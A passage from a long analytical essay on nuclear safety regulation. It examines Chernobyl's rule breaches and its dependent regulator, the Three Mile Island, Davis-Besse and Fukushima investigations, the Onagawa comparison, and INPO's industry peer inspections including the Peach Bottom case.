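The Soviet authorities had written rules against many of these faults. They issued General Safety Provisions in 1973 and more detailed Nuclear Safety Regulations in 1974, and a resolution of July 1975 required the designers of Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 to follow both. When the commission compared Unit 4 with the 1974 regulations, it found breaches of nine articles, all relevant to the accident.

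Under Article 3.2.2, it was "desirable" that a rise in power should not add reactivity. If a rise in power did add reactivity under any conditions, the designers had to prove that the reactor was still safe. They had not made the calculations to show this for power levels below half of the maximum. Article 3.1.8 required alarms when important measurements approached or passed their limits, but the reactivity margin had no alarm. Article 3.3.26 required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably whenever someone pressed the emergency button.

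Complying with Article 3.1.6 might have exposed the other breaches. It required the designers to list every departure from the regulations and get permission for each from the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety. They filed no list, but three state bodies, including that committee, approved the plant's safety report in 1975. Because the design's faults were not officially recognized, nobody worked out how to compensate for them, and the plant's staff received operating instructions that treated the reactor as safer than it was.

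Until 1984 the committee was a division of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which, despite its name, ran the Soviet nuclear programme and was responsible for the reactor's design. (Elsewhere the commission dates the committee's creation to three years before the accident.) After the separation it still belonged to the state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. It was never an **independent regulator**, a public body that can inspect and stop an activity and does not answer to those who run or promote it. The United States ended a similar arrangement in 1974, but Russia set up a separate oversight committee only after the Soviet Union collapsed (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

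The regulations were mandatory, but in practice the designers could decide for themselves whether to comply, much as a company can with a voluntary standard. Chernobyl is therefore more relevant to unenforced promises than its state ownership would suggest. In December 1984 a state council did approve proposals to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the regulations, but its experts overlooked some of the characteristics that caused the accident sixteen months later.

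The rules also had gaps that strict enforcement would not have closed. No rule forbade steady operation at 200 megawatts, and none required the plant's managers to get the test approved by the designers or the regulator. According to an account from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, the plant sent its test plan to the regulator in January 1986 and took the lack of a reply as consent. That account is weak evidence, because it also repeats the claim that staff disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems, which INSAG-7 contradicts. But even in its version, no regulator reviewed the test before it went ahead.

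### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at Leningrad Unit 1, the first RBMK, and released radioactivity. The operators had been running the reactor with a reactivity margin well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, but a commission set up by the design ministry in 1976 recognised that the reactor's own characteristics had contributed. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster emergency system. According to the IAEA annex, nobody told the people in charge of operating RBMKs about the real causes. Steinberg's commission found that the designers had still not completed the further studies recommended in 1976.

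A more specific warning came at the end of 1983. Engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl Unit 4 found that inserting the control rods could initially add reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute wrote in December that a fuller analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations", and proposed a better rod and a limit on how many rods operators could raise completely. In February 1984 the chief design engineer's organisation told the other institutes and all RBMK plants that it intended to set the limit at 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody put the limit into the operating procedures, and the chief design engineer didn't carry out the design changes he had promised. INSAG thought many people had believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

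The people responsible therefore knew about the defect for more than two years, but they probably did not know how bad it was. The commission assumed that they had never calculated the possible consequences, and the three-dimensional computer models needed to do so became available only shortly before the accident. The proposed limit of 150 rods was too weak, since it would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5. A private firm can also see a risk and underestimate it. But a designer who has found that the emergency shutdown system can increase the reactor's power has good reason to calculate by how much, and the institutes did not treat the question as urgent.

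Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced the main corrections. They would put 30 extra absorbers in each core (later 80), double the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30, and keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Computers would recalculate the margin every 5 minutes instead of every 15. Later the plants installed redesigned rods and a separate emergency system that could act within 2.5 seconds.

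The commission took the speed of this response as evidence that the designers had understood the problems before the accident. That is a fair inference for the measures that engineers had already proposed. The measures did raise fuel costs, because extra absorbers waste neutrons and the plants needed richer fuel to compensate. The designers could have added this safety margin before 1986, but they accepted the cost only after the explosion.

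### Why INSAG shifted the blame

In 1986 INSAG attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" (quoted in Muellner) and treated the reactor's features as secondary. In 1992 it withdrew or revised several of its accusations against the operators.

| What INSAG wrote in 1986 | What INSAG concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a rule against running below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
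| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and did; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a signal that would have saved the reactor when the turbine stopped | Procedures required this at low power; the signal might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, and it was more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

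INSAG also learned that inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could initially increase its power, an effect called positive scram. The Soviet delegation had not mentioned this in Vienna, and INSAG wrote that its first report would "certainly" have been different if the delegation had. INSAG now considered that the operators had worked with contradictory instructions, poor instruments and an emergency system that could do the opposite of what they expected.

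The commission's stronger argument against blaming the operators alone was that a similar accident could begin without anyone breaking a rule. In its example, a reactor is running at full power with an acceptable margin of 26 rods when an automatic system reduces its power to 200 or 300 megawatts. About an hour later, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut the reactor down might then make it explode. This is a reconstruction rather than an experiment, but each step was within the design and the operating procedures.

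INSAG still faulted the operators. They had run the reactor with too low a margin that night and for several hours the previous day, and had left the emergency cooling disconnected for far longer than the test needed. They had also raised the control rods so far that even correctly designed ones could not have shut the reactor down quickly. INSAG criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It wrote that they should have stopped and had someone evaluate the change.

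The commission was less critical of the operators. It confirmed the low margin and found a few other breaches, including one involving the emergency cooling, but it also blamed a system of rewards and penalties that encouraged staff to put production plans ahead of safety. It cited psychological studies that had found Chernobyl's personnel no better or worse than those at other Soviet plants. The commission was not neutral, since Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl and worked for a regulator that had reason to blame the designers. However, INSAG accepted most of his case, and he told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institutes had reached essentially the same conclusions in their own 1991 report, which INSAG also printed.

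The interview also shows how hard it was for outsiders to learn the truth, even after the accident. By June 1986 the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible explanations and found that only the one involving the rods fitted the data. It then prepared the Soviet presentation for Vienna, which blamed the operators. Steinberg said he still did not understand why, though he suspected that the design ministry had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. When his commission began work, the design institutes refused to give it the reactor's recorded data, so it got the data from the Supreme Court, which held the documents from the criminal case. INSAG's experts had found the first Soviet account plausible, and without those records they had little way to test it.

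### The origin of "safety culture"

In its 1986 report, INSAG coined the term **safety culture** for the habits and priorities that put safety first throughout an organisation. People soon used the term so loosely that INSAG published a fuller definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). In an organisation with a good safety culture, staff question what they are doing instead of following procedures mechanically, and managers put safety ahead of production when the two conflict.

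INSAG's account of safety culture began with the law, though it included "corporate self-regulation" among the things a good culture encourages. Governments had to pass legislation and support it with regulators who had enough staff, money and power and could work without undue interference. In 1992 INSAG extended its criticism of Soviet safety culture from the control room to the designers, the ministries and the regulators.

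Safety culture has a weakness as an explanation, because almost any accident can count as proof that the culture was poor, in which case the term only renames the failure. INSAG knew the idea was hard to test. It expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it listed concrete signs that an inspector could look for. The specific facts at Chernobyl, such as the emergency cooling left disconnected for 11 hours and the rod warnings that nobody acted on, explain more than the general term does.

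### What Chernobyl shows about regulation

INSAG concluded that pressure to meet production goals is inevitable, so safety needs both a committed operator and a strong, independent regulator that can enforce its rules. The Soviet Union had no such regulator. In *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, Hinderstein (2026), a nuclear-policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, draws a similar lesson and criticises the Trump administration's attempts to weaken American nuclear regulation. She also warns against relying too heavily on an accident at one unusual type of reactor. Only seven reactors of this type remain in use, all in Russia.

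The files support this reading in one important respect. The 1974 regulations already addressed much of what went wrong, including reactivity that rose with power and an emergency system that could not stop the reactor reliably. The designers could have known before the 1986 accident that they were breaking the rules, but no one had both the power and the motive to make them comply.

It is harder to show that an independent regulator would have prevented the accident. INSAG wrote that an independent review would "surely" have found the design faults, but nobody can test that claim. Muellner notes that the Soviet regulator accepted the designers' mistaken calculation of what would happen if the water turned to steam. A more independent body with the same poor computers might have accepted it too. The defect in the rods is a better example of a fault that a regulator could have caught, because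 engineers measured it during Unit 4's start-up, in the weeks before the unit entered service. An inspector who could see that result and withhold a licence would have had a chance to stop the plant from opening with those rods.

Others can read Chernobyl as a failure of the state. The Soviet nuclear industry had no competitors who could win customers with a safer reactor and no private owners who could lose their investment. In Nuclear Engineering International, Steinberg blamed the design ministry's arrogance partly on its "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". His commission found that nobody bore full responsibility for a plant's safety. Ministries made the important decisions, the plants had to deal with the consequences, and reorganisations had abolished some of the bodies that had made those decisions. Courts imprisoned the plant's chief engineer and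 Dyatlov, but the threat of prison for plant managers gave the design institutes little reason to spend more on rods.

This reading is right that Chernobyl cannot show what competition does to safety, because the plant had no competitors. Since no private company ran the plant, the accident also doesn't show that private companies will neglect safety, or that one would have been more careful. A private owner who paid for the fuel would have had the same reason to leave it in the reactor for longer. The owner's liability would also have far exceeded its assets. Hinderstein puts spending on remediation and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars, so an owner with $10 billion in assets could have paid about 1 per cent of it.

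The nuclear industry's shared interest in preventing accidents did not protect the public either. Foreign companies had a great deal to lose from a Soviet disaster, but before the accident they had no way of inspecting the Chernobyl reactor. Afterwards, Italians voted in a 1987 referendum that led their country to abandon nuclear power, and reactor operators around the world founded an association to review one another's plants.

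Both readings accept that nobody outside the Soviet nuclear establishment could force it to fix the rods. They disagree about whether the system lacked an outside inspector or an outside owner, insurer or court with money at stake. For this defect, the inspector seems the better answer, because the evidence lay in internal letters and start-up measurements. A court would normally see these only after an accident, and an insurer only if the designers chose to disclose them. A regulator can demand such records before a reactor starts, but this helps little if it doesn't act on what it finds. Hinderstein sees some of the same faults, including weak enforcement and known problems left uncorrected, behind the 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant, which was run by a commercial company.

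## Accident investigations at commercial reactors: Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The companies that ran Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daiichi had shareholders who could lose money and a regulator that could close the plant, while the Soviet reactor designers had neither. Two of the three companies, Metropolitan Edison in 1979 and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) in 2011, faced little competition because they sold electricity largely as regional monopolies. The pressure on them to economise therefore came mainly from the cost of new equipment and idle reactors.

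### Three Mile Island: a memo that went nowhere

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light only indicated whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

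Emergency pumps automatically began to refill the reactor, but the operators cut the flow because their training had warned them not to let the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, fill up. Water and steam rushing towards the stuck valve at the top of the tank kept its water level high while the water around the core boiled away.

Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had made the same mistake on 24 September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut the emergency water. They were lucky that the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and that someone noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. In February 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that the same error at higher power could uncover the core. He urged the company to send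 clear instructions to every plant with one of its reactors. A colleague worried that the new instructions might cause other problems, nobody settled the question, and 13 months later the company had still not warned the operators at Three Mile Island. The NRC had also looked into the 1977 event but did not pass the lesson on to them either.

The missing safety margin here was the operators' understanding of their own reactor. A letter and some training would have restored it, so cost does not explain why nobody provided them. A better explanation is that the engineers who understood the danger worked for the reactor's supplier, not its owner.

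Metropolitan Edison had also grown used to leaks. One of its procedures required operators to close a backup valve if the pipe beyond the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. A valve had been leaking for some time and the pipe often reached almost 200°F, but the staff had left the backup valve open. So a hot pipe did not alarm them on the morning of the accident. In 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, and no contest to six more, over how its staff had measured and reported leaks from the reactor before the accident. A large enough leak would have required the company to shut the reactor down.

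President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. When it examined why they had not, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, it found that the company's training programme met the NRC's standards, but that the standards themselves were "shallow". The commission thought that both the industry and the NRC had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. It also warned that a large and complicated body of rules could make plants less safe if complying with it took up all the attention that people had for safety.

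That warning is a real problem for the view that mandates are enough. But the Kemeny Commission wanted the NRC reorganised to concentrate on safety, and did not conclude that it should regulate less. The Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, which helped bring about INPO, the operators' own inspection body.

The Three Mile Island accident is also a problem for the argument that market incentives are enough to keep reactors safe. The NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, which Time reported was the legal maximum. Cleaning up the reactor took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, more than 6,000 times the proposed fine. Little radiation escaped, and the commission expected few if any extra cancers. Most of the measurable damage therefore fell on the owner and its customers, so the liability gap was small. The owner had an enormous financial reason to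 prevent the accident but didn't know what it needed to prevent.

### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor vessel

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of about 69 tubes through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. When they withdrew their cutting machine, the nozzle tipped over, although roughly six and a half inches of steel should have held it upright. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, staff then found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, meant to stop corrosion, had been holding back water there at about 2,150 pounds per square inch.

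The lining held, and nobody was hurt. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the task force's report, attributes the discovery of the damage to chance. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue at US commercial reactors since Three Mile Island.

The corrosion came from boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons. When water leaks through a cracked nozzle, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. The industry and the NRC expected the acid to stay dry, and dry crystals do little damage. In tests that imitated a leaking nozzle, however, wet acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year. A leak well below the usual legal limit, and too small for the plant's instruments to measure, could cause this damage,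 so a plant could pass its leakage checks while its reactor vessel corroded.

Engineers had foreseen this kind of damage. French operators found a cracked nozzle at their Bugey plant in 1991, and in 1993 groups representing American reactor owners assessed the danger that leaking acid would attack the vessel. They told the NRC that routine walk-round inspections would find any damage long before it threatened safety. The NRC agreed that November without checking several of the main assumptions. It encouraged operators, but did not require them, to develop better ways of detecting small leaks from the nozzles. When the task force reported nine years later, no operator of this type of reactor had installed such a system.

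Staff at Davis-Besse had many warning signs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 1999 they had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times, although the coolers had previously gone several years without cleaning. The deposits were reddish-brown, and FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, thought the coolers themselves were rusting. It later admitted that it had noticed each problem but missed their "collective significance". It had also repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure around the vessel head, which would have let workers see the steel and clean it properly. The task force found overstretched engineers, a long-standing tolerance of faulty equipment, and a habit of treating symptoms as a way of "minimizing production impacts".

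The NRC's own inspector at Davis-Besse learned in spring 2000 of boric acid on the vessel head, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. His regional office was preoccupied with plants it considered more troubled. Bell (2004), the NRC's inspector general, refers to an "institutional failure" during that spring's refuelling shutdown in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*. Collins (2004), writing on behalf of the agency's staff in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, agreed that the oversight programmes needed improvement.

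Davis-Besse was already shut for refuelling in 2000, when FirstEnergy could have properly inspected and cleaned the reactor vessel. If that work had added a week to the shutdown, a plant of about 900 megawatts, selling electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour, would have lost roughly $4.5 million in sales. Press reports later put the company's bill for repairs and replacement power at about $600 million. The lost-sales estimate is rough, but the comparison suggests that neglecting the vessel was against the company's interest as well as the public's.

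### The inspection that FirstEnergy postponed

In the spring of 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle break off and leave a hole in the reactor vessel. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracked nozzles at every other reactor of Davis-Besse's make.

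FirstEnergy wanted to run Davis-Besse until its next refuelling, at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November 2001. Eight days later the official in charge of reactor regulation decided that the plant could run until 16 February, with some extra precautions, and the NRC never issued the order.

The inspector general investigated that decision and reported in December 2002. NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003) reproduces his five findings and the commissioners' angry reply. He found that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. He also thought the NRC had come to require absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test was only whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The official had told investigators that he never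 intended to issue the order, because he believed he lacked the legal basis.

The commissioners called four of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted the fifth only in part, conceding that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner. They said that the bulletin had always allowed later inspections, and that the agency's experts had unanimously agreed that the extra weeks posed no significant safety concern. The inspection then found nozzle cracks within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the cavity, so the commissioners considered it unfair to judge the decision by it. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argues instead that the cracks and leaks found in the same inspection proved that the staff who drafted the order were right.

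The commissioners have the better argument on the narrow question, because a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed much the same hole 47 days earlier. But their defence depends on what FirstEnergy had told the agency, and NRC investigators later determined that 11 Davis-Besse employees had given it incomplete and inaccurate information in response to the bulletin. The experts had based their unanimous agreement on this misleading information. Even with inspectors stationed at the plant, the NRC could not tell how thoroughly the company had inspected its reactor.

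Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years afterwards. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million and issued orders against five individuals. The company also paid $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to NRC, which continued extra inspections until 2009. The agency also criticized itself. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* lists 51 recommendations for change, and a panel of senior managers accepted all but two. Congress's auditors still wanted the NRC to act more aggressively, but NRC (2004) objected that their draft report lacked balance.

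### Fukushima: an estimate of 15.7 metres

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

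TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and in 2002 raised this to 5.7. That same year a government panel of earthquake scientists warned that a large tsunami could begin anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast, including the part facing Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years to build. In July of that year Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the calculation method first. The study was unfinished in March 2011. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to its regulator on 7 March, four days before the tsunami.

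The executives argued that the estimate rested on an unproven theory and that it was reasonable to ask experts about it. A Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in 2022. In 2025 a higher court overturned that order, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, reasoning that a wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction.

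That ruling weakens the claim that postponing the wall caused the accident, but it does not excuse the failure to take cheaper precautions in the meantime, such as watertight doors or a generator on higher ground. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 stayed dry and kept working, and its power helped the operators save Units 5 and 6.

Stanford researchers Blandford and May (2012) write in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that the possibility of the event at Fukushima "had been anticipated and disregarded". They also object that people took comfort in calling it a once-in-a-thousand-years event. Arithmetic supports their objection, since a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of experiencing such an event. If 50 plants face independent risks of the same size, the chance that at least one of them is hit in that time is about 86 per cent. The French plant at Le Blayais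 had already flooded in 1999, in what people also called a thousand-year event.

Blandford and May observed that, after earlier accidents, plants more often adopted the lessons that also made them run more efficiently, such as standard operating procedures. Plants were slower to accept the immediate expense of protection, such as flood defences, against an uncertain disaster. The economic theory would predict this pattern, though Blandford and May drew it from a brief survey and did not count cases.

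### Regulatory capture in Japan

Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In July 2012 a commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the Fukushima accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described a case of **regulatory capture**, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee.

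People sometimes use "regulatory capture" for any regulator they think too lenient, so the investigating commission's examples matter more than its label. The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could knock out all the plant's electricity. The regulator neither ordered TEPCO to fix this nor told the public. In the 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It decided that they need not and asked the operators to write the justification, which fits the definition of regulatory capture very well.

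Japanese law made TEPCO liable for the damage without limit, which gave it a reason to be careful, but the company could not have paid the full amount. The government took control of TEPCO in 2012, and in 2016 estimated the total cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. A sea wall costing 100 billion yen would have been less than half of 1 per cent of that. But most of the 21.5 trillion was beyond what TEPCO could lose, and when its managers considered the wall in 2008, they did not expect such a disaster to happen.

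### Onagawa, on higher ground

The Onagawa nuclear plant, farther up the same coast, was closer to the centre of the earthquake. Its reactors shut down safely, and a few hundred people whose homes the tsunami had destroyed took shelter at the plant.

| | Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami expected when the owner designed the plant | about 3 m | about 3 m |
| Height of the site above the sea | 10 m | 14.8 m |
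| Tsunami in 2011 | about 14 m | about 13 m |

Tohoku Electric Power, which owns Onagawa, chose the site's height around 1970. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company who sat on its planning committee, knew that a huge tsunami had struck the region in 869. He argued for 14.8 metres when some colleagues thought 12 was enough. No regulator required either height. The company paid for the extra height and saw no benefit from it for about forty years.

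This comparison is the best evidence in these cases that a firm may keep a safety margin without being told to. Both companies answered to the same captured regulator, and both were regional monopolies that could pass much of their costs on to customers, so neither fact can explain why one plant was built higher. Local history can explain some of the difference, since tsunamis had hit the coast near Onagawa in 1896 and 1933 and people there had reason to take the danger seriously. Hirai's stubbornness probably explains some of it too, but an industry can't rely on having someone like him on every committee.

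The table also shows that TEPCO began with a generous margin, with its site 7 metres above the highest wave it expected. The two companies differ partly because Tohoku never faced the decision TEPCO faced in 2008, when new evidence had eliminated the old margin and replacing it meant spending a great deal on a plant that was already running. High ground is also an unusual precaution because later managers can't save money by neglecting it, as they can with training, inspections and cleaning, which need funding in every budget.

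The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant faced a decision more like TEPCO's and did improve its tsunami protection. In 2007, Ibaraki prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a higher tsunami forecast. The prefecture did not license reactors, but the owner responded by building a higher wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami stayed below the top of the wall, but water came in through an opening that workers had not yet sealed and disabled one pump. The others kept running. The Tokai wall was much smaller than the one TEPCO had considered, so this case shows only that a company will sometimes pay for a modest improvement when a public body draws attention to the risk.

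Onagawa's operator was lucky as well as careful. The earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre, so the tsunami stopped less than a metre below the site. Some seawater still got into a basement through an opening near the shore, and only one of the plant's five outside power lines survived.

### Weak regulators and well-chosen cases

Davis-Besse suggests that regulation makes a difference, even though all three failures happened under it. No operator installed better leak detection when the NRC merely encouraged it. The NRC was too trusting and nearly too late at Davis-Besse, but after it set a date and drafted an order, the threat of compulsion led FirstEnergy to shut the reactor down six weeks earlier than it had wanted to. The inspection that followed led to the discovery of the hole.

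The NRC also doesn't belong in the same category as the Japanese regulator. The inspector general's finding about money looks like a symptom of capture, and the Kemeny Commission had complained in 1979 that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience first. But the NRC had an inspector general who could publish such a finding, and it kept Davis-Besse shut for two years. Blandford and May think a strong, independent regulator is necessary for safety but not sufficient. These cases fit that view, but they can't prove that such a regulator is necessary, because none of the plants operated without a regulator.

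Investigations are also a biased sample, because governments appoint commissions after disasters and not after a plant prevents one. Three reports on failures can show that regulated companies let safety margins shrink, but not how often they do. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. The Babcock & Wilcox memo looks unmistakable now, but in 1978 it was one of many warnings circulating among engineers, and most of the others have been forgotten because no accident followed.

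The same bias makes Onagawa look better, because the plant is famous only because the tsunami came. Other companies may have paid for high ground on coasts where no great tsunami has struck, and their spending still looks like a waste of money.

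## Case study: how American reactor operators came to inspect one another

The Onagawa plant was built on high ground partly because one member of a planning committee insisted on it. American utilities tried to make that kind of pressure for safety routine. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every nuclear plant in the country and press the weaker ones to improve. No law required them to do this, and INPO still has no legal power over any reactor.

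Wallace (2011), a former senior executive at Constellation Energy, which owned reactors, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that the industry had lost the public's trust and feared what would come next. Ellis (2015), who used to run INPO, gives much of the credit in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* to one forceful leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory for every utility with a reactor. If he is right, utilities had to join even though the government did not require it.

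The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which he interviewed well over a hundred people. The title refers to the shared fate of reactor owners. Rees describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. He calls the result "communitarian regulation" and discusses at length the pressure that members put on one another.

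### Paying for someone else's accident

Reactor owners may also have to pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times, each operator buys a fixed amount of liability insurance for its own plant. If an accident does more damage than that policy covers, every operator in the country must contribute to the rest, up to a maximum for each reactor it owns. If the damage exceeds the policy and these contributions combined, the operators owe nothing more unless Congress changes the law.

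If the maximum were $150 million per reactor, a company with ten reactors could owe $1.5 billion for an accident at a plant its engineers had never visited. Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that utilities founded INPO because they noticed it after Three Mile Island.

The pact doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because a company that has an accident pays no more per reactor into the common pool than the others do. It does give all the operators a reason to fund a body that polices them, but that reason was not enough by itself. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, and the utilities did not start inspecting one another until an accident frightened them.

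### How an inspection works

INPO inspects plants against written standards. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), these are broader than the NRC's rules and go beyond the legal minimum, but each utility can decide how to meet them. Members help write the standards, and INPO has the final say. Ellis compares the process to an "open book quiz", because operators know in advance what the inspectors will ask.

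The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies, described a typical inspection. A team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. On site they watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns. They don't work from a checklist, because INPO believes checklists encourage people to stop thinking.

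Peer inspection addresses one of Shavell's objections to regulation, that officials usually know less about a firm's equipment than the firm does. The inspectors are engineers who run similar reactors, so they are hard to mislead. They also bring the host plant's good practices back to their own plants.

At the end of the visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and shares the results with the chief executive and site managers but not with the public. Every member's chief executive attends INPO's annual conference, according to Wallace, and Ellis lists peer pressure among the things that make the system work. INPO's board also consists mainly of chief executives, who Ellis says are willing to criticise their peers. An executive who could dismiss a letter from federal regulators may find it harder to dismiss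 criticism from people who run the same kind of plant and may suffer from his mistakes.

INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from all its members and sends out those relevant to other plants. Before Three Mile Island, a supplier's warning about stuck relief valves had circulated only within the supplier's offices. Under INPO's system, plants are supposed to share such lessons. GAO gives the example of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where poor maintenance and training led to a loss of outside power in June 1989. INPO sent every utility an account of the incident that September.

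Training is one of two parts of the method that depend on more than peer pressure. INPO accredits the courses that teach people to operate and maintain a reactor. Gallier's (2026) interview with INPO's Jeff Place, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that a panel of five people, three of them from outside the utilities, decides every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC checks the process annually and accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule. A utility that lost its accreditation would therefore have a problem with the regulator as well as with its peers.

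The other is insurance. INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities sponsor and which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement power. Wallace says a plant's rating affects both its premium and the cover it can get. A bad rating therefore costs money even if nobody outside the industry hears of it. But GAO found in 1991 that the companies insuring the utilities against claims from the public did not receive these evaluations.

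Wallace recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that the industry's senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority.

### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that INPO could manage alone. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant and owned it jointly with other utilities. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988, which Philadelphia Electric passed to the NRC later that month. Pate was defending his organisation's record, but he could support most of what he describes with documents from the time.

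| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive | |
| December 1985 | Returned early and gave the plant its lowest rating, 5 | |
| April to June 1986 | Sent a follow-up team; Pate met the chief executive privately | Criticised the company's managers in a formal assessment |
| October and November 1986 | Raised the rating to 4 | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
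| 31 March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Lowered the rating to 5 again | Rejected the company's explanation of what had gone wrong |
| January 1988 | Pate wrote to the board | |

INPO identified the problems early and described them well. After the 1984 visit, its team told the company that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront people who did poor work. A year later, Pate wrote to the chief executive that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". The company's executives responded so defensively that he sent a special letter about their reaction. The plant kept running for more than two years while INPO used nearly everything its method allows, including early inspections, low ratings and private meetings with the company's leaders.

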